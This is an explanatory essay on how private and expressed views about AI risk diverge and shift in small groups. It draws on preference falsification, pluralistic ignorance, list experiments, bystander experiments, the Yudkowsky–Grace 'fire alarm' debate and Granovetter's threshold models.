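# How small-group discussion shapes expressed views on AI risk

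## Private views, expressed views and how to tell them apart

What people say about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) depends partly on who is listening. For example, an engineer at an AI company might think that systems like the one her team is training could escape human control and do enormous harm. She might say nothing when her manager asks at the weekly meeting whether anyone has concerns about the next release, but tell one colleague at lunch that she is frightened.

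The colleague, who had never thought much about the matter, goes back to his desk worried too. Suppose both of them speak up at the next meeting. The manager hears two people express worry for the first time and may conclude that opinion in the team has shifted, but only the colleague has changed his mind, since the other speaker already believed what she said. Telling a change of mind from a newly expressed view is the main difficulty in studying how conversation affects opinion about AI risk, which includes harms up to and including human extinction. Psychologists, economists and survey researchers have worked on related problems for about a century, mostly in other areas such as racial segregation, student drinking and support for dictators.

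### Terms

A person's private view is what she believes about a risk, and the best available measure of it is usually an anonymous answer, such as an engineer ticking "very worried" on an unsigned form. Her expressed view is what she says under her own name or in front of others. It can vary within a day, since she might say nothing about the risk in a meeting and then give a strong opinion at lunch. A change in her expressed view is disclosure if it brings that view closer to a private view that has not changed, and persuasion occurs when the private view itself changes, for good reasons or bad.

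Preference falsification is stating a view one does not hold because of what others would think of the true one. Had the engineer told her manager "no, I'm happy with it", she would have done exactly that. By keeping quiet she only hid her view, though a manager who takes silence for agreement will not notice the difference. The economist Timur Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, used the idea to explain why revolutions such as Iran's in 1978–79 surprise even the people who lead them. He defines a private preference, x, as the position a person would take in a secret ballot, and a public preference, y, as the one she conveys to others. Both run from 0 (the government's programme) to 1 (the opposition's). She picks the y that makes this sum as large as possible:

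R(y) + N(1 − |x − y|)

R is the reputation a person earns by taking position y in public, and it rises with the share of people who publicly take the same side. N is her satisfaction from being honest, which shrinks as y moves away from her private position x. Falsifying her view therefore reduces that satisfaction by N(1) − N(1 − |x − y|), so someone with mild doubts loses less by hiding them than a convinced opponent does.

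In Kuran's model, a citizen ignores any effect of her own words on the outcome, because one voice among millions hardly matters. An engineer on a team of eight cannot assume this, because her objection might delay a release. That gives her a reason to speak, or to keep quiet if her bonus depends on the release, which the model leaves out. Kuran also holds each person's private preference, x, fixed, so people in his model change sides publicly as the opposition grows, sometimes in a rush, without changing their minds.

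It is hard to say how common the behaviour is. Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification* reports on confidential interviews with 1,452 students at Northwestern University and the University of Michigan, 88% of whom said they had pretended to hold more progressive views than they did. But the interviewers asked whether students had *ever* done this, so a single instance counts, and the figure gives little idea of how far students' views in a given seminar differ from what they say there.

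Pluralistic ignorance occurs when most members of a group misjudge what most of the others privately think. For example, seven of ten engineers might be worried about AI while each of the seven believes that hardly anyone else is. In *A century of pluralistic ignorance*, the psychologist Dale Miller (2023) describes one of the earliest cases, from a survey of college students that Daniel Katz and Floyd Allport published in 1931. Most of the white fraternity members said they had no personal objection to admitting racial minorities, but they kept voting to exclude them because they thought most other members objected.

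Miller argues that the label covers two different mechanisms. In a large group, people see only a sample of the others, and the most visible members are often not typical. In a small group, everyone sees everyone, but everyone is hiding how they feel. Students who are lost in a lecture keep their hands down for fear of looking stupid, notice that no other hands are up, and decide that the rest have understood. Each knows why her own hand is down but doesn't apply the same explanation to the others. People also overestimate how much their feelings show, which psychologists call the illusion of transparency. The engineer may think that she looked uneasy in the meeting and that her colleagues, who looked calm, were calm.

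A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* contrasts this with mutual knowledge, where each person knows the fact but may know nothing about what the others know. A team of engineers has mutual knowledge if each of them reads at her own desk that most of the team is worried, and common knowledge if the manager reads the result aloud with everyone in the room. Persuasion's *Why Authoritarians Fear Common Knowledge* argues that people under a hated regime may all be unhappy yet stay passive because they lack the common knowledge they would need to act together.

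A small group here means roughly two to fifteen people who can all speak, such as colleagues at lunch, a team in a meeting or a table at a workshop. In an audience, most people only listen. Someone addressing two hundred listeners learns little about any one of them and cannot easily take back what she said. In a group of six, she can hint at a doubt, see who nods, and stop there. The upper limit is a rule of thumb, and a meeting of eight in which only the director talks is closer to an audience.

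### Splitting a change into persuasion and disclosure

Let P be the share of a group that is worried in anonymous answers, E the share that says so by name, and G = P − E the gap between them. It follows that

change in E = change in P − change in G

A change in the share of people who are privately worried (P) is persuasion, and a fall in the gap (G) between that share and the share who say so openly (E) is disclosure. In an invented example, eight of twenty engineers are worried when they answer anonymously (P = 40%) and four say so under their own names (E = 20%), so G is 20 points. After an afternoon of small-group discussion, nine are worried and all nine say so, which puts P and E both at 45% and G at zero. E has risen by 25 points, of which 5 points (one engineer) are persuasion and 20 points (four engineers) are disclosure.

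In a second hypothetical team of twenty, only four people are worried at the start, and all four say so. This team also ends the afternoon with nine worried people who speak up.

| Invented team | P before | E before | P after | E after | Persuasion | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | 20% | 45% | 45% | 5 points | 20 points |
| Second | 20% | 20% | 45% | 45% | 25 points | 0 points |

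A manager who goes by what people say out loud sees the same thing in both teams, 20% and then 45%.

P, G and E measure net shares, so individual changes in opposite directions can cancel out. In the first team, three engineers might have become worried while two stopped worrying, and P would still rise by only one engineer. Discussion can also change private views without changing expressed ones. If P and G both rise by ten points, E stays the same. G can also be negative. In a group where worry about AI is the respectable opinion, some people will express more worry than they feel, and candid conversation would lower E.

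*When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020) studies the share of people who say yes to a direct question minus the true share, which is nearly G with the sign reversed. It compares direct questions with indirect ones across some 30 years of studies and finds biases that are typically smaller than 10 points. The bias was larger for support for authoritarian regimes, which people overstated by 14.2 points on average in studies where one would expect overstatement, according to a list of corrections to the paper, *Errata On Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)*. These numbers probably understate the gap in a workplace, because the engineer has to answer her manager, while a survey respondent answers a web form or an interviewer she will never meet again.

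### What a study has to measure

To separate persuasion from disclosure, a researcher needs to measure people's private and expressed views both before and after the discussion. Named answers alone give only the change in expressed views. Anonymous answers alone give the change in private views, but don't show whether anyone has started to voice theirs.

The scheme leans heavily on the anonymous answer, and Blair and colleagues offer a way to judge how much weight it can bear. On their theory a person shades her answer only when four conditions hold together:

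- she has some person or group in mind as she answers;
- she thinks that they could learn or guess what she said;
- she thinks she knows which answer they would prefer;
- she expects a cost if she gives a different one.

An unsigned form removes the second condition if people believe their answers are anonymous, though six colleagues may doubt this if the form asks for their job titles. A friend at lunch hears everything the engineer says, but the engineer expects no penalty from him. In either setting, people can still shade the truth to think well of themselves. The theory also assumes that people have a settled view to report. Many have never formed one about AI risk, and a first conversation may create their private view. Under the account above, that counts as persuasion, even though they had no earlier view to give up.

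Even with all four numbers, a researcher can misjudge the effect of discussion. If a company announces an alarming accident between the two surveys, everyone may become more worried, including people who never joined a discussion. So the study also needs a control group, randomly assigned to have no discussion, that answers the same questions on the same dates. Suppose P rises from 40% to 43% in a large control group. Then the discussion accounts for only two of the first team's five points of persuasion, and the news accounts for the other three. The researcher has to make the same subtraction for G. Adding a group that reads the same briefing material without discussing it would help show whether the talking or the reading caused the change.

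A plain before-and-after survey has none of this protection, and it can mislead through demand effects, a common problem in which participants give the answer they think the organiser wants. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (2024), a critique of how AI researchers use surveys, lists demand effects among the known limitations of surveys and warns that respondents may agree with a statement whatever they actually feel. If a group that campaigns on AI safety hosts the afternoon, hands out the reading and then asks how worried everyone is, the guests can guess which answer the group hopes for. Anonymity does not prevent this, because people can still try to please a host on an unsigned form. The polite answer then appears in P, where it looks just like persuasion. A control group that stayed at home is not much help either, since it had no host to please. It would be better to have somebody with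 no connection to the event ask the questions again some weeks later.

Self-selection is the other common problem. People decide for themselves whether to come, stay or answer, and those who do differ from those who don't. In the example of the twenty engineers, eight were worried. If four of the unworried ones get bored and leave before the second survey, the worried share of those who answer goes from 8 in 20 to 8 in 16, so P rises from 40% to 50% even though nobody has changed their mind. Following the same individuals through both surveys catches this error. It cannot fix self-selection at the invitation stage, where the people who accepted were already more curious or more anxious than their colleagues, and a discussion might not have moved the absent ones in the same way.

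### List experiments

People will not admit to some views even on a form that promises confidentiality. A list experiment estimates how many people hold such a view without identifying them. The researcher randomly splits the respondents into two halves. One half reads, say, four harmless statements and reports how many are true of them, but not which. The other half reads the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "I think my employer's work could end in catastrophe". If the first half averages 1.9 and the second 2.3 (invented figures), then about 40% of respondents hold the sensitive view. The method assumes that people count honestly and that the extra statement does not change how they answer the others. It also fails to protect anyone to whom all five statements apply, because a count of five reveals that they hold the sensitive view.

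Aronow, Coppock and colleagues (2015), in *Combining List Experiment and Direct Question Estimates of Sensitive Behavior Prevalence*, advise researchers to ask the direct question alongside the list experiment wherever they can. If nobody falsely claims the view, the true share is the share who admit it, plus the share who deny it multiplied by the list estimate among the deniers. Suppose 20% admit to being worried, and among the other 80% the average counts from the two lists differ by 0.25. The true share is 20% + 80% × 0.25 = 40%. Where people answer the direct question under their own names, the first term is E and the second is G.

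Blair and colleagues' worked example is a survey of 1,927 Kenyans after the 2007 elections, which used both list and direct questions. The two methods gave similar estimates of how many people had received money from a party or politician, but the list estimate was clearly higher for how many had voted for someone *because* of the money. Apparently people found it easier to admit taking the money than to admit that it had influenced their vote.

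List experiments are less precise than direct questions because half the respondents never see the sensitive statement and the harmless statements add noise. Blair and colleagues calculate that a list experiment needs 28,000 respondents to match the precision of a direct question put to 2,000. With 1,000 respondents, the list experiment is the better choice only if the direct question's bias exceeds 5.6 points, according to the corrected figure in the *Errata*. Researchers can therefore use the method to estimate the private views of a country or a large profession, but not those of a team of twelve.

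Agreement between the two methods is also weaker evidence of candour than it looks. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, asked workers on Prolific, a site that recruits people for paid studies, whether they had ever used an AI tool to help complete one. Of those asked directly, 11.3% said yes. The list experiment gave an estimate of 14.2%, a difference well within chance. But the researchers also had the chat histories of 408 workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly, and 68.4% of those had used it on a study at least once. Some of the gap may reflect differences between the samples. Only about 63% of the surveyed workers used ChatGPT that often, and the 408 had submitted some 1,750 studies each on average, which gave them many chances to use it at least once. Even so, the gap is hard to explain by sampling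 alone. Some of the surveyed workers may have forgotten, or not counted one quick query, or concealed their use in both formats. A list experiment protects anonymity, which helps only with people who remember using AI and would report it if nobody could trace the answer to them.

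## The smoke-filled room and the dispute over a fire alarm for AI

The psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley (1968), in *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, studied how people respond to a possible danger when others are in the room. Students filled in a questionnaire while the researchers piped white smoke in through a vent. The smoke was harmless, but the students did not know that. Some were alone, some sat with two actors told to ignore the smoke, and some sat in groups of three with no actors. The researchers recorded whether anyone reported the smoke.

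| Who was in the room | Who reported the smoke |
|---|---|
| One student | 75% of students |
| One student and two passive actors | 10% of students |
| Three students | at least one student in 3 of 8 groups (38%) |

The last row counts groups, and a group counts as reporting if any of its three members did. If each student had independently reported with probability 0.75, all three would have stayed silent in about 1.6% of groups (0.25³), and someone would have reported in the other 98%. The observed 38% is a rough figure because there were only eight groups, but even the top of its 95% confidence interval (about 9% to 76%) is well below 98%.

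By the same formula, each student's chance of reporting would have to be about 14.5% for somebody to report in 3 of 8 groups, since 1 − 0.855³ = 0.375. That is close to the 10% rate among students who sat with two actors, so three students who knew nothing about the smoke apparently held one another back almost as much as the actors did on purpose.

Afterwards, the students who had stayed in the room all said they had decided it was not a fire. Many thought the smoke was steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and several thought it was smog the researchers had added to imitate a city. Two thought it was a "truth gas" to make them answer the questionnaire honestly. Almost all said they had paid little or no attention to the other people in the room.

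### Yudkowsky's argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky applied the experiment to AI in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the safety of advanced AI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that could match people across roughly the full range of intellectual work. Some researchers argued at the time that AGI was too distant for safety work to be useful yet, and that the work could wait for clearer signs that it was near. Yudkowsky replied that the signs would never be clear enough.

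Yudkowsky reads the smoke experiment as a case of pluralistic ignorance. Nobody wants to look panicky, so each student acts calm while glancing at the others, who are also acting calm. A fire alarm lets people leave without looking foolish, because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. Yudkowsky thinks the alarm does this even though it is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door. He cannot recall ever leaving a building because of an alarm and finding a real fire. He concludes that people who see smoke and hesitate believe they are unsure about the fire, when they are really worried about how they will look.

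He suggests a thought experiment to check whether the same is true of AI. Someone gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving within some number of years and finds this too uncertain to act on. If they would act once everyone on Earth shared that estimate and agreed on what to do, their reluctance had little to do with uncertainty, because the probability is the same in both cases. But the reason need not be embarrassment either. An engineer might refuse to slow her own project while competitors race ahead, yet gladly slow it if everyone did, because only joint action would work.

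The rest of the essay explains why AGI will have no equivalent of the alarm:

- People close to a breakthrough often fail to see it coming. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one.
- The date of a breakthrough depends on what the best-informed people know, and everyone else is further behind.
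- Researchers judge how far off AGI is by how hard their work feels with current tools. Work at the frontier always feels hard, so this feeling will not change in time to warn them.
- Every milestone is open to a deflating interpretation. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people mostly learned that a machine could play chess without general intelligence. Yudkowsky was more impressed by AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, but he accepts that anyone could say the same about Go.

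Yudkowsky also describes a conference panel at which most of the well-known AI researchers on stage agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers. Yudkowsky inferred that the panel's earlier confidence was not based on any model of progress, and that they had expressed it largely because it suited the occasion. If he is right, the panelists had hardly any private view behind the one they expressed. But this is one panel, as he remembers it, and experts also go quiet when they expect people to quote a specific prediction back at them.

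He therefore argues that anyone who waits until concern about AGI is respectable will act too late to help much, so people should act while it still feels awkward.

### Grace's reply

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, which studies the future of AI, answered Yudkowsky in *Beyond fire alarms*. Grace (2021) is agnostic about whether AGI will get a fire alarm, but she argues that people do not need one and that even real fire alarms do not work as he says.

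People often ignore fire alarms. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, an alarm rings too, and the participant sitting with actors still stays put. (Dominic Abrams, the psychologist in the film, told Grace that the participants were real but that his team never wrote up the results.) In another film, people hear an alarm and wait in their places for instructions, then move quickly when a warden in a vest tells them to go. Grace also mentions the 1979 fire at a Woolworths shop in Manchester, which killed ten people, all of them in the restaurant. Some customers reportedly wanted to finish their meals although they could see the smoke and hear the alarms. Grace is unsure how well supported this last anecdote is. Together, the anecdotes show that an alarm does not reliably get a group to leave, but they don't show how often it fails.

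She also doubts that an alarm can create common knowledge that leaving is acceptable, because people who have seen others ignore an alarm cannot be sure what the rest of the room will think of them for leaving. Grace thinks alarms work through a mixture of simpler mechanisms. They wake people who are asleep, make an unbearable noise, and, in schools and dormitories, convey an order from an authority.

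An alarm also lets a nervous person point to something other than her own fear. Grace sees a direct parallel with AI, where it is easier to say "have you seen what this model can do?" than "AI frightens me". A little evidence of this kind helps a little, even if only a few people have seen it.

Grace then asks how other risks came to public attention. For the ozone layer, the nearest thing to an alarm was a 1976 report by the US National Academy of Sciences, which scientists produced because a smaller number of people were already worried. Concern about recombinant DNA, the splicing of genes from different organisms, began with a few scientists and grew until it led to a conference at Asilomar in California, though some colleagues objected to the end. Even the bombing of Hiroshima did not produce immediate agreement on what to do, since Japan had not surrendered three days later. Grace says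 she knows some of these cases only from quick reading. Nearly all of them are also risks that people eventually took seriously. A danger that everyone was too embarrassed to mention would be much harder to think of, so the list cannot show how often embarrassment keeps people from raising a risk.

In Grace's account, a group's concern changes gradually. Somebody casually asks whether anyone else can smell something, another person says yes, a third goes to look, and the group becomes more worried or less. The same process can reduce concern. Grace was once with colleagues in a foreign city when they heard a very loud bang. They remarked on it, joked about bombs and changed the subject, but she kept worrying and looked it up on her phone. She suspects that anyone else who was worried took the jokes as reassurance. When someone does act, it becomes easier for the next person to act, much as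 each new protester makes it easier for others to join in Kuran's model of revolutions. This is partly why Grace favours smaller rooms and raising a worry with one person first.

Yudkowsky and Grace agree more than the titles of their essays suggest. Yudkowsky accepts that the limits of respectable opinion can shift without an alarm, citing the effects of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and Elon Musk's tweet about it. Grace suspects that people will act together on AI too late. They disagree mainly about what someone should do in the meantime. Yudkowsky wants people to act now because he thinks waiting for agreement will never work. Grace thinks this goes too far, because a person who knows only that no alarm is coming has learned nothing about whether there is a fire. She advises people to ask how much embarrassment has lowered their level of concern and to correct for it.

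### Fear shame and its rivals

Yudkowsky's argument relies on a hypothesis Grace calls "fear shame", that people are less cautious in public because they expect others to judge them for being afraid. If this holds for AI, more people are worried than say so. Grace finds the idea plausible from her own experience. During the Covid pandemic she was embarrassed to wear a heavy-duty respirator among people in lighter masks, even when wearing it had no other drawback. But she doubts that the research supports the hypothesis as well as it seems to.

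Her main worry is that the experiment does not show whether people alone or people in groups are making the mistake. Three people have more information between them than one, so if none of them looks alarmed, it may be sensible to be less alarmed. Perhaps people on their own are too jumpy and company corrects them. The smoke was harmless, so the students who sat through it were right. Experimenters cannot put people in real danger, which makes it hard to know whether the same groups would have sat through a real fire. Deferring to others is especially reasonable in the condition with actors, since two calm strangers might know something. It is harder to justify in the groups of three, where nobody knew anything beyond what they could all see and so could learn little from the others' calm.

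Grace also notes that many acts feel just as hard in company even though they would not make anyone look afraid. Her examples include wearing a cape, correcting a professor's equation, and leaving a room full of people because hundred-dollar bills seem to be falling outside the window. She finds it hard to wear a bigger mask than everyone else, and a friend finds it just as hard to wear none when everyone else has one. Fear of looking fearful cannot explain all these cases. Perhaps people dislike standing out in any way. Or perhaps someone who stands up to leave is implicitly asking the others to follow, and it is painful when nobody does.

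This last explanation and fear shame predict different effects when someone says, "I'm just going outside because I'm an unreasonably cautious person." She has admitted to being fearful, which should make leaving harder if fear is the source of the shame. She has also made clear that nobody needs to follow her, which should make leaving easier if the implicit request is the problem. Grace's intuition is that leaving would be easier. An experimenter could test this by suggesting the excuse to only some participants.

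If the general dislike of standing out is the stronger force, it would keep engineers quiet about AI whenever they were more worried or more relaxed than their team. Grace points out that people express plenty of concern about other things, often on thin evidence, when their own side shares it. She still guesses that pressure against showing fear is somewhat stronger overall than pressure to show it.

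### Later research on bystanders

Other experiments on emergencies help show which parts of the smoke result carry over to AI. In an earlier one by Darley and Latané, each student sat alone and heard what seemed to be another participant having an epileptic seizure. Of those who believed that nobody else was listening, 85% responded before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who believed that four others could hear it too. The students could not see one another, so they had no calm faces to misread and less reason to worry about how they looked. Darley and Latané's explanation was that a bystander who cannot see the others can tell himself that somebody else must already be helping.

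This second mechanism, diffusion of responsibility, does less harm to the group's overall response. If five bystanders each respond independently with probability 0.31, the chance that at least one responds is 1 − 0.69⁵ = 84%, almost exactly the rate for a lone bystander. The groups of three in the smoke were far less likely to respond than a lone student. The emergencies were different, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a group does worse than one person when its members can watch each other doing nothing.

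People's reactions also depend on who is with them. Psych Web's *Bystander Apathy* describes a 1969 experiment at Columbia University by Latané and Judith Rodin, in which students heard a woman fall and cry out in the next room. Pairs of friends were more likely to help than pairs of strangers. This result fits both misreading and embarrassment as explanations, because a friend's blank face is easier to read and people mind looking foolish less in front of a friend. Under either explanation, an engineer is more likely to get an honest reaction from a friend than from a meeting of people she barely knows.

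The danger in the smoke experiment was ambiguous, and the presence of others has less effect when danger is clear. In *The unresponsive bystander*, Fischer, Greitemeyer and colleagues (2006) had participants witness a man becoming violent towards a woman. When the man was small and skinny, 50% of participants who were alone went to help, compared with 6% of those sitting with another supposed participant. When he was large and brutal, the figures were 44% and 40%. The researchers had predicted this, partly because people recognise dangerous emergencies faster and more clearly. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011), a meta-analysis of decades of such studies, found that the presence of others reduces helping on average, but less so in dangerous situations.

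The evidence from real fights is even more encouraging. In *Would I be helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues (2020) examined security-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in the Netherlands, South Africa and the United Kingdom. At least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten, and Discover Society's *The Helpful Bystander* (2019) puts the typical number at three or four. This is consistent with the laboratory work, because a crowd can be very likely to produce a helper even when each member is unlikely to help, as in the seizure calculation. The team also doubted that the level of danger was what mattered and, according to the university's press release, carried by Medical Xpress (2019), thought that any signal of conflict was enough to bring people in. Fischer's team differs on the role of danger, but both sets of results fit the idea that people act when they can tell what is going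 on.

AI risk is at the ambiguous end of this range. A fight is obvious to everyone who sees it, whereas two competent engineers can look at the same test result and disagree about whether it is a warning. This favours Yudkowsky, who expects the evidence to remain arguable. The laboratory results give less support to his view that people will stay stuck until an alarm goes off. Even in the smoke experiment, someone reported the smoke within minutes in three of the eight groups, and people worried about AI have years to read, ask a friend or change jobs. Nobody has run the experiment with a danger that unfolds that slowly, so the size of the effect in the laboratory is a poor guide to its size in an AI company.

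### Concealment or a changed reading

The students who stayed in the smoke may have suspected a fire and hidden their suspicion, or the calm of the people around them may have convinced them that there was no fire. Yudkowsky leans towards the first explanation, while Latané and Darley preferred the second. If other people's calm changed how the students interpreted the smoke, that counts as persuasion, even though nobody made an argument.

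The silent students told the researchers afterwards that they had ruled out a fire. If so, being in a group had changed how they interpreted the smoke. But "I thought it was steam" was a more comfortable answer than "I was afraid of looking silly", so the interviews recorded the students' expressed views, which may not match what they thought at the time. The students also said they had ignored the other people in the room, which is hard to reconcile with the difference those people made, so they may not have known why they stayed.

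The time students took to notice the smoke is better evidence, because it does not depend on what they said. Students who were alone typically noticed it in under five seconds. With others present, the first person to notice typically took 20 seconds, even though more people were there to see it. Latané and Darley thought that people keep their eyes on their own work around others to avoid seeming to stare. If so, the presence of others affected what the students saw before they had any fear to hide. They could still have hidden fear later. In the filmed rerun, one woman said she had looked for the slightest reaction from someone else before doing anything, so she seems to have been suspicious but undecided.

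Hortensius and de Gelder (2018) propose a third explanation, in which the presence of others increases a bystander's distress and she freezes by reflex, depending on her personality. This may explain inaction during a seizure in the next room better than inaction over a worry that lasts for months.

The remedy depends on which explanation is right. Suppose a team of engineers sits through a calm presentation of a worrying test result. If several of them are hiding their concern, the manager can collect anonymous written answers at the end and read them out, so that the worried engineers learn they are not alone. If the calm in the room has changed their minds, they will write that all is well, and hearing the answers will make everyone more confident in a judgement that none of them reached alone. The manager could guard against both problems by sending each engineer the result separately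 and collecting anonymous answers before the meeting. Those answers would record what the engineers thought before they saw the others' reactions, and a second set after the meeting would show whether those reactions had changed their minds.

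## Raising a worry with one person, then with more

A team can collect anonymous answers only if somebody is willing to organise it. Otherwise an engineer who is worried about AI has to find out what her colleagues think by talking to them, and she may not want to start with all of them at once. Grace describes how people usually get round this problem. They try the worry out on one person, in a form they can take back, and go further only if the reply encourages them. She gives the example of a couple:

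1. A woman mentions the worry to her boyfriend as a joke.
2. He doesn't laugh much, so she admits that it could conceivably be real.
3. They speculate about it together and learn a bit more.
4. She says that she is actually a bit worried, and he says that he is too.
5. She starts to feel out her friends.

Each step commits her a little further, and she takes it only after seeing how he responded to the last one. Grace thinks people talk about AI the same way. Someone who would hate to sound like a feverish believer in the technology can still wonder aloud whether image recognition might be misused. If that is well received, they can be a little more alarmist next time.

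Grace offers this account as a guess from her own experience, without data. Psychologists and economists have tested some of the steps separately, but in experiments about drinking, climate change and women's employment rather than AI. None of these experiments followed people from a first joke to a public statement.

### Why people start with a joke

A joke keeps the speaker from looking scared, but it also makes it easy for the listener to do nothing. If the engineer says "I think this could go terribly wrong", she is asking her colleague to agree, and refusing would be slightly awkward. He can laugh at "well, at least we won't need pensions" and talk about something else. In terms of Kuran's model, she has not yet taken a public position by joking, so she hasn't risked her reputation. If he looks blank, she can say she was only joking.

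But a deniable remark gets a reply that is hard to interpret, because joking back is the safest response for a worried listener too. Suppose that 60% of the engineer's colleagues are worried, and that half of the worried ones and all of the unworried ones would laugh along. Then 70% of her colleagues would laugh (30% who are worried and 40% who are not). If she takes every laugh as a sign that the other person is relaxed, she will be wrong about 43% of the time (30/70).

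The same process can therefore also reduce the worry people express. When Grace and her colleagues heard the loud bang in a city square, the first joke about bombs could have opened a serious conversation, but others answered with more jokes. Grace suspects that the jokes reassured the worried people in the group, which would mean that their private views changed. But some people may have hidden their worry instead, as Grace did.

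Concern can also die down for a good reason. At about three o'clock one morning, Grace's boyfriend asked her whether she could smell smoke. She could, but she had already checked the house, and people on Twitter were smelling it too, so the fire was probably large and far away. He went back to bed. This conversation might have sounded much like the one about the bang, since in both somebody mentioned a danger, got a calm reply and let the subject drop. But Grace had looked into the smoke before she reassured him, while nobody in the square had any information about the bang. An engineer whose colleague dismisses her worry can find out whether he has a good reason by asking him why he isn't worried.

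Grace also suggests that listeners respond with kindness and curiosity instead of laughter to concerns that sound wrong, particularly concerns about risks.

### Smaller rooms

Grace makes two proposals for people who organise discussions, one of which she calls "smaller rooms". If 500 people heard a fire alarm while sitting in 100 rooms of five instead of one auditorium, some groups would probably leave, and anyone who saw them go might follow.

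One of her reasons is that five people can establish common knowledge more easily than five hundred, for example by going round the table. Her other reason is that mentioning smoke to one person isn't so hard, and if both people are concerned, they can leave together more easily than one could leave alone. She predicts that the students in the smoke experiment would have left sooner if their fake task had involved messaging each other in pairs. An experimenter could test this by making that small change to the original design.

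Dividing people up also gives them more chances to react. Suppose a hundred groups of five sit in separate rooms, and each group has a 10% chance of leaving, independently of the others. Then about ten groups leave, and the chance that none does is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or roughly 0.003%. But there are also a hundred chances for a false alarm. If one group talks itself into a panic and the others can see it, small rooms may spread a mistake faster than an auditorium would.

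The other proposal is an "escalating scale of company". An organiser who expects people to be afraid to dissent in front of the whole room could have them discuss the question first with one person and then in a small group. Grace adds in a footnote that this may only work for people who can hold a view somewhat different from the one they are most comfortable expressing. A participant who believes whatever is easiest to say has no differing view to disclose to her partner, so if she comes out of the conversation worried, it is because she was persuaded.

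An organiser can assign partners at random, but in ordinary life people choose whom to confide in. An engineer will probably start with the friend most likely to sympathise, then try people that friend recommends. She could end up with six worried confidants and no idea what the other forty people in the department think. Their agreement is weak evidence that the danger is real, because she picked them for being likely to agree. Psychologists have also found group polarization in like-minded groups of this kind.

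### A threshold model

When two colleagues share a worry over lunch, they have not yet changed what anyone says in a meeting. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) shows how to work out when a small start like this spreads. In his models, people choose between two actions, and the benefits and drawbacks of each depend on how many others choose it. A person's threshold is the number or proportion of others who must act before she does, which is the point where the benefits to her begin to exceed the drawbacks. Granovetter uses everyone's thresholds to calculate how many people end up acting.

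In a hypothetical team of ten, six people are privately worried about AI. Ada and Ben would each say so in a meeting once one other person had. Carla would need two others to have said so first, Dev three, Emma four and Farid five.

| Situation | Thresholds of the six | How many speak |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody talks in private | 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0 |
| Ada and Ben agree to speak together | 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 6 |
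| Ada and Ben speak together, but Carla needs three others | 1, 1, 3, 3, 4, 5 | 2 |

If nobody talks in private, nobody raises the worry in meetings, because each of the six is waiting for somebody else. Suppose instead that Ada and Ben discover over lunch that they are both worried, and agree to raise it together. Each then has the one companion they need. Carla joins in after hearing two people, which makes three, enough for Dev. Emma joins after him, followed by Farid.

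If Carla needs three others instead of two, only Ada and Ben speak. The average threshold among the six rises only from 2.67 to 2.83, but the number who speak drops from six to two. Macy and Evtushenko credit Granovetter with shifting attention from the average level of interest in a group to how that interest is distributed. A manager who surveyed both versions of this team would find the same number of worried people and almost the same average willingness to speak, so she could not predict from those figures that only two people would speak in one of them.

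Ada and Ben could get the stalled team to speak up by first bringing Carla and Dev into their private conversation. Carla and Dev each need three others to speak with them, so all four can speak at once, and Emma and Farid will follow. In general, the members of a group can start together if none of them needs more companions than the rest of the group provides. This is a reason to confide in a few more people after the first, before speaking publicly, as Grace recommends.

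Ada still has to find Ben, and if the ten colleagues pair up at random for lunch, the two have a one in nine chance of eating together. With new random pairs every week, they have a 51% chance of meeting at least once in six weeks. Splitting the team into two groups of five would put them in the same group 44% of the time, but with three other people listening. If they are as cautious in a group of five as in a full meeting, neither will raise the worry first. Pairs take longer to bring the right people together but make it easier for them to talk.

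Nobody changes their mind in this example, so the share who speak rises from 0% to 60% only because people disclose views they already held. In a real team, an observer could not tell disclosure from persuasion by thresholds alone, because hearing two colleagues might give Carla the courage to speak or convince her that there is something to worry about.

In the example, every speaker counts equally, nobody backs down after speaking, and the four unworried colleagues stay quiet throughout. In practice, a senior engineer's voice may matter more than those of three interns, and the unworried colleagues might argue or make fun of Ada, in which case the others might need more company before they spoke. Nobody knows the thresholds in advance, and a small error in one of them can reverse the prediction, so the model is of little use for forecasting what a particular team will do. But it does explain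 how two teams with nearly the same private views can behave so differently, much as Kuran explained why revolutions take people by surprise.

### A single ally

Experiments on conformity are some evidence that many people have low thresholds. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked participants to judge the lengths of lines in front of actors posing as participants, who had all given the same wrong answer. Schroeder and Prentice (1998), in *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students*, cite his work as showing that even one dissenter sharply reduces a group's power to make people conform. Grace mentions film of the experiments in which an actor gives the right answer, and the participant then gives it too and is friendly towards him. She guesses that in a smoky room, one other person willing to take the smoke seriously would often be enough for the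 two of them to report it.

The lines had an obvious right answer, so a participant who gave it only when he had an ally had probably seen it all along. The ally seems mostly to have made him willing to say it. AI risk has no answer that people can check by looking. An ally who says she is worried may encourage a colleague to admit what he already thought, but she may also give him an opinion he did not have.

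### Telling people what others think

An ally shows a worried person that she is not alone. An organiser can do the same by telling a group what its members privately believe. Schroeder and Prentice tried this at Princeton University, where earlier surveys had found that students were less comfortable with campus drinking than they thought the average student was. The researchers wanted to know whether students would drink less if they learned this.

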